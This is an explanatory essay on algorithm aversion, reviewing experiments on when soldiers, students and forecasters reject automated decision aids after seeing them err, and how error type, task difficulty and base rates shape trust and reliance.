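# Algorithm aversion in military operators: rejecting automated guidance after seeing small errors in simulation

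## What it means to reject a decision aid too soon

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject algorithmic advice that would improve their results. Much of the research on it uses civilians and civilian tasks, such as forecasting how well students will do. It also matters to armed forces, which give their personnel more and more automated advice. Mayer (2023) writes in *Trusting machine intelligence* that commanders already rely on computer outputs such as collateral damage estimates and targeting solutions for air and missile defence. All such systems make mistakes, so an operator who uses one for long enough will see it fail. Some operators then stop using it, even though it would still have served them better than their own judgement.

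*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments from research for the US Army in which college students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained one soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. A computer routine called the "contrast detector" searched the picture for contrasts that suggested a human being, then displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students then took as long as they liked to decide whether the soldier was there. In one experiment, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group.

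Suppose the green circle appears on a slide where the student plainly saw a soldier, so the student knows the detector has made an error. How much should that one error count against the detector on the next slide, and on the hundred after that?

### Disuse and algorithm aversion

The contrast detector is a decision aid, a system that offers a judgement or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Its reliability is the share of its judgements that are correct under stated conditions. Its errors are false alarms, in which it reports a soldier who is absent, and misses, in which it fails to report one who is present.

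Most of the vocabulary for what people do with such aids comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. By "use" they mean that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, and "disuse" is neglect or under-use, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. They also define "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. Dzindolet and colleagues judge misuse and disuse against what a rational decision maker would do, which is to rely on an aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that case, so switching off a bad aid does not count as disuse. Misuse is relying on an aid when one would do better to ignore it.

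Automation bias is closely related to misuse. It means using automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so following wrong advice or missing what the aid did not flag.

The term "algorithm aversion" is newer than any of these. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined it, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* Their 2015 paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, studied 2,367 civilians, some in a university laboratory and some online, who forecast either the success of business-school applicants or the rank of US states by airline passengers. By then military researchers had studied much the same behaviour for years and called it disuse. The Army report of 2001 describes experiments in which students refused the contrast detector after learning how many errors it had made. It also cites work from the 1990s on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm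 that has sounded wrongly before.

The newer term, "algorithm aversion", has two senses, and confusing them leads to misreading much of the evidence. It can mean rejecting an algorithm after seeing it err, or rejecting one for any reason. The 2015 paper's subtitle uses the narrow sense, "after seeing them err", and the design of the experiments fits it. Before choosing between a statistical model and a human forecaster, some participants saw the model's earlier forecasts beside the true outcomes. Others saw a human's forecasts, both, or neither. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often than people who had not. That difference is aversion in the narrow sense. It does not explain every rejection, because some participants rejected the model without having seen it make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that there must be other causes.

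Later authors often drop the condition that the person has seen the algorithm make an error. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) defines the term as reluctance to use algorithmic predictions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as a tendency, conscious or not, to resist algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgement. Under these broader definitions, a person can be averse to an aid when they first encounter it.

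Some research on soldiers also uses the broad sense. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, with members of the general public, and counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was 44.4% among the cadets and 45.1% among the public. These figures describe only behaviour, because the study did not measure trust before and after the advice. The label also applies whether or not the participant had ever seen the aid fail, so the figures do not show the share of cadets who rejected advice because they had seen the aid err. Measuring that share requires a comparison group that saw no errors, as in the forecasting experiments.

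### Three ways to measure reliance

Reliance is what a person does with the aid's advice. Researchers observe it in three main ways, and the same person may look averse on one measure and compliant on another.

One way to measure rejection is to see whether people change their answer after advice, most cleanly by recording their answer before and after they see the advice. The Fort Sill experiment that showed the detector's result first had no earlier answer to compare, so the researchers measured disuse by how often students erred when the detector was right, and misuse by how often they erred when it was wrong. The coding of the West Point data is similar.

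Counts of this kind have a weakness, because nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the advice is correct. If an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator whose own view of the slide makes him more than 90% sure of the opposite answer should overrule it, provided that his confidence is sound and his errors are independent of the aid's. He will sometimes overrule correct advice, and these cases will count as aversion even though he used the aid properly. A single rejection is therefore very weak evidence of aversion, but a high rate of rejection is still informative, particularly where people reject good advice that they had little reason to doubt.

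Researchers can also measure rejection by asking people to choose whose answers will count. In another set of Fort Sill experiments, the students answered each slide before they saw the detector's verdict. At the end, they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would determine their reward, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Dietvorst and colleagues used the same kind of choice in their admissions task, where participants chose whether their bonus for ten forecasts would depend on the model or on a human. This measure captures a general policy toward the aid, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "rejecting an aid". But it is rather blunt, because it forces an all-or-nothing decision, usually once, on people who in real work could accept some advice and refuse the rest.

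The third measure is handing over control. In experiments from the early 1990s, recounted by Dzindolet and colleagues, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and could switch at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally. This setup lets a researcher track reliance minute by minute and see how long people avoid the automation after a failure.

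### Why trust and reliance can part ways

Trust is a person's belief that the aid will serve the task well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Trust in automation*, a review of the field, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They warn that a definition that merges the two will confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload or self-confidence. Military writing sometimes merges them. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reviews research for US plans to pair soldiers with intelligent machines. It lists surveys, brain recordings and willingness to act on a system's advice as measures of trust, although acting on the advice is reliance under Lee and See's distinction.

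The distinction between trust and reliance matters most after an error. A drop in trust scores when an aid fails does not show that operators will abandon it, though researchers often infer this. An operator may trust the aid less but keep using it for lack of time to do the work by hand. Lee and See also mention operators who trust an aid and mean to use it but don't, because they have no time to engage it or the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Muir, an earlier theorist of trust in machines, had predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly. In the pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray's participants rarely changed how they divided control between themselves and the automation during a session, even after failures. They tended to stay with whichever form of control they had started with.

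People's reliance on an aid can also fall further than their trust in it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how much confidence they had in the model and in the human forecaster. Seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it, but it lowered their chance of choosing the model by more than the loss of confidence could explain. Most participants who reported equal confidence in the two chose the human. The researchers suggest that people who have not seen a model at work may give confidence ratings that mean little, or that the ratings may not capture the dislike that a visible error produces. In either case, a questionnaire alone would have understated the rejection.

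Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing its perceived reliability with their own. If an operator lowers his estimate of the aid's reliability from 90% to 86% and puts his own at 75%, he should rely on the aid as much as before, even though he trusts it less.

### When a rejection is premature

That comparison makes the meaning of "too soon" more exact. If an operator working alone is right on 75% of the slides and the aid is right on 90%, then over 200 slides the operator makes 50 errors and the aid makes 20. An operator who stops using the aid for good therefore makes about 15 more errors in every 100 slides.

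The operator does not know the figure of 90%, however, and has to estimate it. An aid this good will make at least one error in its first ten slides about two times in three, so the estimate has to cope with errors from early on. A convenient tool for the purpose is the Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the values that the aid's reliability might have between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, fix its shape. They work as if the operator had already seen *a* correct answers and *b* errors. Each new correct answer adds one to *a*, and each new error adds one to *b*. The expected reliability is the share of correct answers in the running total:

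expected reliability = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same distribution, with separate parameters for each person, to predict the trust people report in a robot after its successes and failures. Such a model describes people's trust whether or not the evidence justifies it. If every answer is instead counted exactly once, the distribution gives the belief that the evidence supports, which can then be compared with people's behaviour.

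Two operators might both expect the aid to be right 90% of the time. One has good grounds, such as a trial run in which it gave 18 correct answers out of 20, and starts from a Beta(18, 2) prior. The other has heard only a sentence or two about the aid and starts from Beta(1.8, 0.2), which has the same mean but a tenth of the weight. The aid is then wrong every time.

| Errors in a row | Expected reliability from Beta(18, 2) | Expected reliability from Beta(1.8, 0.2) |
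|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 |

The well-informed operator should keep using the aid through four consecutive errors. The fourth lowers his estimate of the aid's accuracy to 75%, equal to his own, and only a fifth takes it below that. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes five errors in a row about once in 100,000 runs of five, so such a run gives him reason to think that something has changed. If the aid also gives correct answers, he should tolerate more errors, and stop using it only when they exceed four plus a third of the number of correct answers. After 30 correct answers, that would take 15 errors.

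A single error makes it reasonable for the poorly informed operator to switch to his own judgement, because his estimate of the aid falls to 0.60, well under his own 75%. The switch worsens his results, since the aid is in fact better than he is. It therefore counts as disuse, which depends on results, but not as premature rejection, which means dropping an aid although the errors seen so far do not show that it is worse than the alternative. I would not expect him to stay away for long if he can still see the aid's verdicts while he works alone. Two correct answers bring his estimate back up to 0.76, and if he still refuses the aid after that, his refusal is premature.

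The same arithmetic shows that trust should fall quickly and recover slowly whenever expectations are high. Starting from Beta(18, 2), a correct answer raises the estimate by about half a percentage point, and an error lowers it by more than four. An experimenter therefore needs more than this asymmetry to show that people are unfair to machines.

Dzindolet and colleagues asked students who had not yet worked with the contrast detector how many errors it would make in 200 slides. The average answer was about 14, or a reliability of 93%. This kind of question measures how reliable people expect an aid to be, but not how confident they are in that estimate. Students who know an aid only from the instructions may be very unsure of their estimate, so their first switch away from the detector could be sensible.

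That defence is much weaker when operators have had long experience with feedback. After 200 slides with 20 errors, both of the operators above should put the aid's accuracy at 0.90, whatever they believed at the start. Yet in a 1999 experiment cited in the Army report, 67% of students ignored an aid even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. In the forecasting experiments, too, many participants can fairly be said to have rejected the model too soon. Of those who saw both forecasters at work, 83% saw the model beat the human. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even those who saw the model win were reliably less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

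The benchmark counts all errors as equally bad, which suits the Fort Sill task, where the researchers told students that they were. On a real watch, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the operator's 50 errors are 10 misses and 40 false alarms, and the aid's 20 errors are 18 misses and 2 false alarms. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator's errors add up to 90 units of harm and the aid's to 92. The operator then does slightly better alone, despite making more than twice as many errors. The two do equally well when a miss is 4.75 times as harmful as a false alarm.

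Higher stakes alone do not have this effect. If every error becomes ten times as harmful, the aid keeps its full advantage. Dzindolet and colleagues nevertheless suspected that people would put in the effort themselves when the penalties were grave, and that disuse might therefore be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. This was a conjecture, because the experiments they describe did not vary the consequences of an error.

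An error may also reveal a condition in which the aid always fails. The simple benchmark assumes that errors fall at random, but a detector that relies on contrast could fail at dusk. If all 20 of its errors fall on 20 slides taken at dusk, an operator who always follows it makes 20 errors and one who always ignores it makes 50. An operator who overrules it only at dusk makes about 5, assuming that he is still right 75% of the time in that light. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for this ability to discriminate. Trust has functional specificity when it reflects the abilities of particular functions or modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in those abilities over time or between situations. Both improve calibration, the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an aid and how good the aid is.

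In the worked example, the operator keeps a separate tally for dusk. He has little experience of the detector in that light, so one error there can justify working alone until daylight, while his estimate for daylight stays at 0.90. But every error has some feature that could define a new condition, such as foliage, distance or the angle of the sun, and an operator who starts a new tally for each one will find a reason to reject the aid every time it fails. A separate tally for dusk is easier to justify than most, because anyone who knows that the detector relies on contrast could have predicted the failure.

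## How a visible error lowers trust in a machine

An operator who knows an aid's record should trust it only slightly less after one more error, but people often seem to react more strongly. Researchers commonly explain this by saying that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so an error stands out and they remember it better than the correct answers around it. On this account, they then infer that the machine is unreliable in general and stop relying on it.

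Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves his usual route to avoid traffic, gets to work 20 minutes late, and learns that the traffic was lighter than it looked. Most people would go on trusting their own judgement after this mistake, but many would hesitate to use a navigation device again if it had made the same one. The example combines several claims, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

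### What people expect before they see an error

People do tend to start out thinking well of algorithms. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported a series of experiments in which most participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

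Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

In one experiment, 202 people estimated how heavy a person was from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those told that it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and those told that it came from other people gave it 0.30. The results were similar when people forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully use either label without changing its quality. They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the task about strangers,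 and on average the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Nobody in these experiments learned how accurate the algorithm had been, so the results describe people's attitude before any visible error. On that point they agree with the earlier forecasting experiments. Logg and colleagues reran the airline-passenger task of Dietvorst and colleagues with 403 new participants, using only the version in which people see no past forecasts. 88% bet on the statistical model over another participant's estimate, and 66% bet on it over their own.

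But people can view an algorithm favourably without expecting it to be nearly perfect. Participants in the airline task rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.76 out of 5, and the people judging the photograph moved less than halfway toward the algorithm's answer. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice pooled the estimates of 314 earlier participants, so the best policy was to adopt it outright. People gave it an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for one other person's advice. This was still disuse, and no visible error had caused it.

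The Fort Sill research gives a more direct figure. Students there predicted about 14 errors in 200 slides, and anyone who expects an error roughly every 14 slides should not be shocked by the first one. The average may hide some students who predicted no errors, and predicting errors in the abstract may not prepare a person for watching the detector miss a soldier in plain view. Still, these results support a modest version of the first step, in which people expect more from a machine than from a person. They give little support to the idea that people expect the machine almost never to fail.

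### Trust in the soldier detector after errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of Fort Sill with the help of an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

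Explaining why a detector made an error can keep a student from concluding that it is generally unreliable. A student who sees the detector report a soldier on an empty slide, without knowing why, cannot tell which other slides will cause the same mistake, so the error lowers trust in every later report. If the student knows that the detector responds to contrast, a false alarm caused by a dark, man-shaped shadow need not lower trust in its report on an evenly lit field.

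However, the explanation also raised trust and reliance when they were unwarranted. If students had used it to work out which verdicts to believe, it should have helped them reject a poor aid as well as accept a good one. They may instead have treated it as an excuse for all the aid's errors. The studies therefore show that knowing why an aid errs softens people's reaction to its errors, but not that it makes them better judges of the aid. The trust ratings should also be read with some caution, since Dzindolet and colleagues called for research to develop valid and reliable questionnaires for trust in automation.

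Memory may matter less than the proposed sequence implies. In the 1999 experiment where most students ignored the better aid, they knew both error totals, so they did not have to recall how often it had been wrong. Misremembering the number of errors therefore cannot explain their choice, although a vivid error could still have influenced them more than the totals did.

### What the forecasting experiments add

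Four of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues isolate the effect of watching the model perform, because they include participants who never saw it do so. In the admissions task, participants played the part of an admissions officer and predicted the percentile rank of past business-school students among their classmates from application data such as test scores and interview quality. They also read that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of students.

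In the practice stage, which the control group skipped, participants saw results for 15 applicants, one at a time. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In another version, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. The airline task was similar, with ten practice forecasts of a state's rank followed by one paid forecast.

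Dietvorst and colleagues report that participants who had seen the model perform chose the human forecaster most of the time. The table gives participants' confidence in each forecaster on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged separately across the groups that had seen that forecaster perform and those that had not. The errors are averages from the practice stage.

| Task and number of participants | Average error, model and human | Confidence in model, unseen → seen | Confidence in human, unseen → seen |
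|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, model or self (361) | 23 and 27 percentiles | 3.10 → 2.56 | 2.65 → 2.57 |
| Admissions, model or another person (354) | 23 and 27 percentiles | 3.29 → 2.86 | 3.06 → 2.88 |
| Airline ranks, model or self (410) | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | 3.49 → 3.32 | 2.96 → 2.96 |
| Airline ranks, repeated (1,036) | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | 3.68 → 3.35 | 2.88 → 2.84 |

In every study, people lost confidence in the model after seeing its forecasts. They reliably lost confidence in the human only in the study that used another person's forecasts, even though the human made larger errors than the model in every study. Their choices followed the same pattern, since seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce their tendency to bet on the human.

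People who had watched both forecasters chose the model less often than people who had never seen it. A rough estimate from the test statistics puts the gap at most at about 41 percentage points in the first admissions study, 24 in the second, and 13 and 16 in the airline studies. The researchers ran the larger airline study as a check because some similar studies before the first one had given weaker results. The effect held up with two and a half times as many people, although it was much smaller than in the first admissions study.

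The model's errors in the admissions task were not small. It missed the true percentile by 23 points on average. If the students in the pool were spread evenly over the scale, guessing the 50th percentile for everyone would have missed by about 25. On the paid forecasts, the model came within five percentiles less than twice in ten attempts. A participant who had imagined a sophisticated model and then saw this record had good reason to lose confidence in it, but it was a mistake to prefer a human who did even worse.

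In the airline task, the model made about half as much error as the human, and people lost less confidence in it and shifted their choices less than in the first admissions study. The tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people were responding partly to how good the model looked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would reverse the effect, for instance if the model predicted every outcome exactly, but none of their groups saw such a model. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish a special dislike of a model's errors from ordinary disappointment at its accuracy.

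Disappointment could also explain part of the difference between model and human. In the first admissions study, confidence in the model started at 3.10 among people who had not seen it, while confidence in the human started at 2.65, so confidence in the model had further to fall. After the practice stage, the two ratings were nearly equal, at 2.56 and 2.57. This could happen without people holding machines to a harsher standard, if they expected more of the model at first and then found that both forecasters were poor. Disappointment does not explain why so many people with equal confidence in the two then bet on the human.

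### From lower trust to rejection

The last step is the move from distrust to disuse. Lee and See write in their review that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, and the forecasting experiments illustrate both points.

Dietvorst and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Lost confidence in the model accounted for part of the drop in choosing it, while confidence in the human accounted for none. This fits the proposed sequence, but the evidence that lost confidence caused the drop is weaker than the evidence from comparing groups. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the model, so they can be sure that seeing it changed people's choices. But they asked about confidence only after participants had chosen, and someone who had just bet against the model may have rated it lower to be consistent.

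In the airline studies, people who had seen the model still had more confidence in it than in the human on average, by about half a point in the larger study. Yet they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it were.

People can also reject an aid more often without trusting it any less. In one study, all 206 participants made forecasts and saw the model's, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast only had to be within 20 percentiles to earn a dollar than when the rules were stricter. Participants with the easier target were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). The easier target had made them feel more capable, although the model was still the better choice.

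### Whether people forgive the same error in a human

The story about the navigation device depends on comparing how people react when a machine and a person make the same mistake. Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Gaffe, a law student, call people's greater readiness to forgive the person "asymmetrical forgiveness". Their review, *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), lists it among five causes of aversion. The other four, which don't require anyone to have seen an error, are a desire for agency, moral or emotional unease, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, and ignorance of why algorithms do well.

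Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues saw the actual records of the model and the human, and the human was usually further off. The paper also describes the result as a reaction to "the same mistake", but participants did not see the two make identical errors. Their tolerance of the human is more striking because the human's errors were usually larger, but the study leaves open how they would have reacted if both had made the same error.

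Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, tested this more directly and found the reverse. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, participants used uncrewed ground vehicles to search an office building and received recommendations from teammates they believed to be human or robotic. They were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. The study measured behaviour, so the result concerns reliance and not just stated trust.

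Logg and colleagues cite another exception. In 1998, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga found that people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system" (a computer program built to imitate a specialist) than from a person. Dijkstra reported in 1999 that this preference persisted even after people saw the program err.

Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Ross's participants could accept or refuse each recommendation, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments had to make a single choice between two sources. The human source in those experiments was often the participant, and people may excuse their own errors for reasons that do not apply to a teammate's. If people also assume that any attentive person will notice a body on the floor, an obvious miss may surprise them more in a human than in a robot, and Ross's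 result would then fit the expectation account. Testing that explanation would require asking people beforehand how often they expect each kind of teammate to fail.

Taken together, these experiments make it hard to defend a general rule that people forgive humans more readily than machines. There is much stronger evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

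### Professionals and serving operators

Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public. Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 people from an online labour market. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. Participants received advice labelled as human or algorithmic and could then revise their answers.

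The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice, less than the roughly 30% typical in research on advice. When the advice was labeled as algorithmic, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Three forecasts are a small basis for judging accuracy, particularly since the advice on sanctions gave a 12% chance to an event that happened.

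The professionals had seen no errors from the algorithm in the experiment, so their rejection of its advice was not a reaction to a visible error. They also discounted advice from other people, so they were not especially averse to machines. Recording only how often they rejected the algorithm's advice would have made them seem algorithm averse. They may have had bad experiences with forecasting tools at work, but they were not asked about that in the experiment.

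A study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory comes closer to the military setting. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) tested 22 trained operators of the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones in the Army's flight simulator. The researchers wanted a reliable way to raise and lower operators' trust, so that they could later study how fatigue affects it. They were also concerned about disuse, and mention Shadow operators who reject a highly reliable automatic landing feature and land by hand, which requires a complex checklist and makes human error more likely.

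Each operator flew one 60-minute mission, searching for an important target in a busy civilian area while also testing a new target identification system. The system sent an alert with the location of each suspected enemy armoured personnel carrier, and the operator had to check the spot and report whether the vehicle was there. For 11 operators, 90% of the alerts were correct, and for the other 11, 70% were. The remaining alerts were false alarms.

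Wilson and colleagues expected a large effect, and a 2011 meta-analysis they cite gave them reason to. In it, Hancock and colleagues combined earlier studies of trust in robots and found that the robot's performance affected trust more than the user's characteristics or the surroundings did. But Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either of two standard trust questionnaires. For one questionnaire, they report a test statistic of 3.0 with a probability of 0.77. These figures are incompatible, and the decimal point is probably misplaced, since a statistic of 0.30 would fit the probability. The researchers also recorded how operators used the system, such as how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but reported results only for the questionnaires.

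A sample this small can show very little. The researchers expected the groups' average trust to differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. They planned to recruit 34 operators, which would have given them about an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, but COVID-19 restrictions cut recruitment short at 22, which lowered the chance to about 60%. The chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would still matter in practice, was only about 20%.

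The observed difference on the second questionnaire was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If it favoured the more accurate system, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 0.9 in the expected one. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with one almost as large as the researchers had hoped for, so they do not show that trained operators are indifferent to an aid's errors.

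Some individual results pointed in the expected direction. Operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. These two answers are weak evidence, because the full questionnaires showed no difference. Wilson and colleagues also grouped the operators by how tired they felt and found the largest gap in trust among the most tired, who had come to the simulator after a duty day of more than 12 hours. But the analysis split 22 people into six groups averaging fewer than four each, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the pattern. It would be reasonable to test the effect of fatigue in a larger study, and the researchers cite earlier work in which sleep-deprived operators became more sensitive to an aid's failures.

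Even a larger sample could not have shown how an operator's trust changed after the first false alarm, because the researchers measured trust only after the mission. Both groups also used a system that gave false alarms, so the study compared more errors with fewer. If the system gave ten alerts in the hour, the two groups would have differed by only two false alarms. To test the proposed sequence, a study would have to record what operators expect beforehand, track both trust and use after each error, and include a group whose aid makes no errors. It would need about 64 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

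## Why some errors cost more trust than others

Two aids can make the same number of errors but lose different amounts of their users' trust. The loss depends partly on which cases the aid gets wrong and partly on whether it raises a false alarm or misses a threat.

### Errors on cases the operator finds easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested in 2006 whether an aid loses more trust when it fails at something the operator can do easily. Participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. In the second, some participants saw the aid err only on difficult trials, while others also saw it miss targets or raise false alarms on easy trials. In both experiments, participants who had seen errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials,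 where they most needed help.

Errors on easy tasks do more damage to trust, probably because people infer that an aid that can't find a soldier in plain view can't find one behind a bush either. This kind of inference usually works for judging other people. For example, a student who cannot add fractions will probably not manage algebra. An expectation that machines are nearly perfect explains the pattern less well, because it would make any error surprising, not just the easy ones.

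The inference assumes that the same cases are hard for the aid and the operator. The contrast detector from the Fort Sill experiments shows how this assumption can fail. Such a detector has little contrast to detect when a soldier stands in the open in a uniform as bright as the grass behind him, although a person would recognise his outline at once. The detector might still pick up a faint contrast in deep shade that a person overlooks in three quarters of a second, so missing the soldier in the open is weak evidence that it would miss one in the shade.

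Sometimes the assumption holds. Fog or a poor camera makes a picture harder for both people and machines, and an aid that fails on clear pictures may well do worse on blurred ones. An error on an easy picture also helps predict errors on similar pictures. People looking for a plainly visible letter T among other letters typically miss 5 to 10% of the targets, mostly through random lapses that a second look would correct. But a fixed computer routine gives the same result each time it processes the same picture, so an operator who sees the detector miss a soldier on bright grass should expect it to miss the next one there.

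To see how much harm the mistaken inference can do, suppose an operator finds 100 of 200 slides easy and the other 100 hard. Working alone, he is right on 95% of the easy slides and 55% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. Two aids are each right on 90% of the slides, but they make their errors on different slides.

| | Aid that errs on easy and hard slides | Aid that errs only on hard slides |
|---|---|---|
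| Errors on 100 easy slides | 10 | 0 |
| Errors on 100 hard slides | 10 | 20 |
| Operator's errors if he always follows the aid | 20 | 20 |
| Operator's errors if he follows it only where it beats him | 15 | 20 |

The aid that makes errors on easy slides is the more useful of the two, because the operator can correct most of those errors himself and the aid is better where he is weak. But it will probably look worse to him. If nobody tells him the right answers, he will recognise nearly all of its ten errors on easy slides, where he needed no help, while he can hardly tell who is wrong on the hard ones. If those ten errors lead him to ignore the aid on the hard slides too, he makes 50 errors instead of 15.

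### Compliance and reliance

Operators can respond differently to a warning aid's alarms and its silences. Compliance means acting when the aid warns, while reliance, in the narrower sense used here, means staying at ease when it is silent. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, a talk on automation in future air transport, Yamani (2025) gives the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it sounds are complying, and people who stay at their desks while it is silent are relying on it.

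False alarms should mainly damage compliance, because operators learn that an alarm may mean nothing. Misses should mainly damage reliance, because operators can no longer assume that silence means all is well. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, aimed to demonstrate these separate effects. Their participants navigated a simulated drone through several mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Operators who suspect that the aid misses faults have to keep checking the gauges themselves, which takes time from navigation and search, so a miss can harm performance on tasks unrelated to the aid.

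The two effects may not be fully separate. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, describe a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley that compared a miss-prone aid with one prone to false alarms. In the usual sense of the terms, which Zuniga and colleagues reverse, the false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while the misses lowered only reliance. False alarms would then be the more damaging kind of error, but perhaps only because they are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts the operator's work, while a miss can go unnoticed.

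Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task* by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. In their experiment, 68 people used a collision-warning aid to monitor drones. Yamani, one of the researchers, lists the conditions as a perfect aid and aids that were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. The researchers measured both trust and behaviour.

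Misses and false alarms reduced trust about equally, and trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. As predicted, participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms. A trust questionnaire alone would have shown about the same trust in the two imperfect aids, but not that people were using them in opposite ways.

Some of this behaviour is good calibration. Suppose that 50 of 100 encounters would end in a collision and an aid is wrong in 30. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid gives 80 alarms, of which 50 are correct, and it is correct all 20 times it gives no alarm. If all 30 are misses, its 20 alarms are all correct, but it is wrong 30 of the 80 times it gives no alarm. An operator who treated both aids alike because both are 70% reliable would be using them badly.

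Yamani also reports that trust statistically explained the effect of errors on compliance, but not their effect on reliance. People may start checking a silent aid because they have learned that its silence is uninformative, regardless of how much trust they would report on a questionnaire. The result comes from a single civilian experiment, part of a research programme for NASA, and Yamani calls error rates of around 30% unrealistically high.

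### Why most alarms from a good aid can be false

Even at a more realistic error rate, false alarms remain a problem if threats are rare. Suppose 2% of cases are threats, and an aid catches 95% of threats but raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it would catch 190 of the 200 threats and raise false alarms on 490 of the 9,800 harmless cases.

| | Threats | Harmless cases | Total |
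|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives an alarm | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Aid stays silent | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

The aid is right in 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, a reliability of 95%. But only 190 of its 680 alarms are right, which is about 28%. The general formula is:

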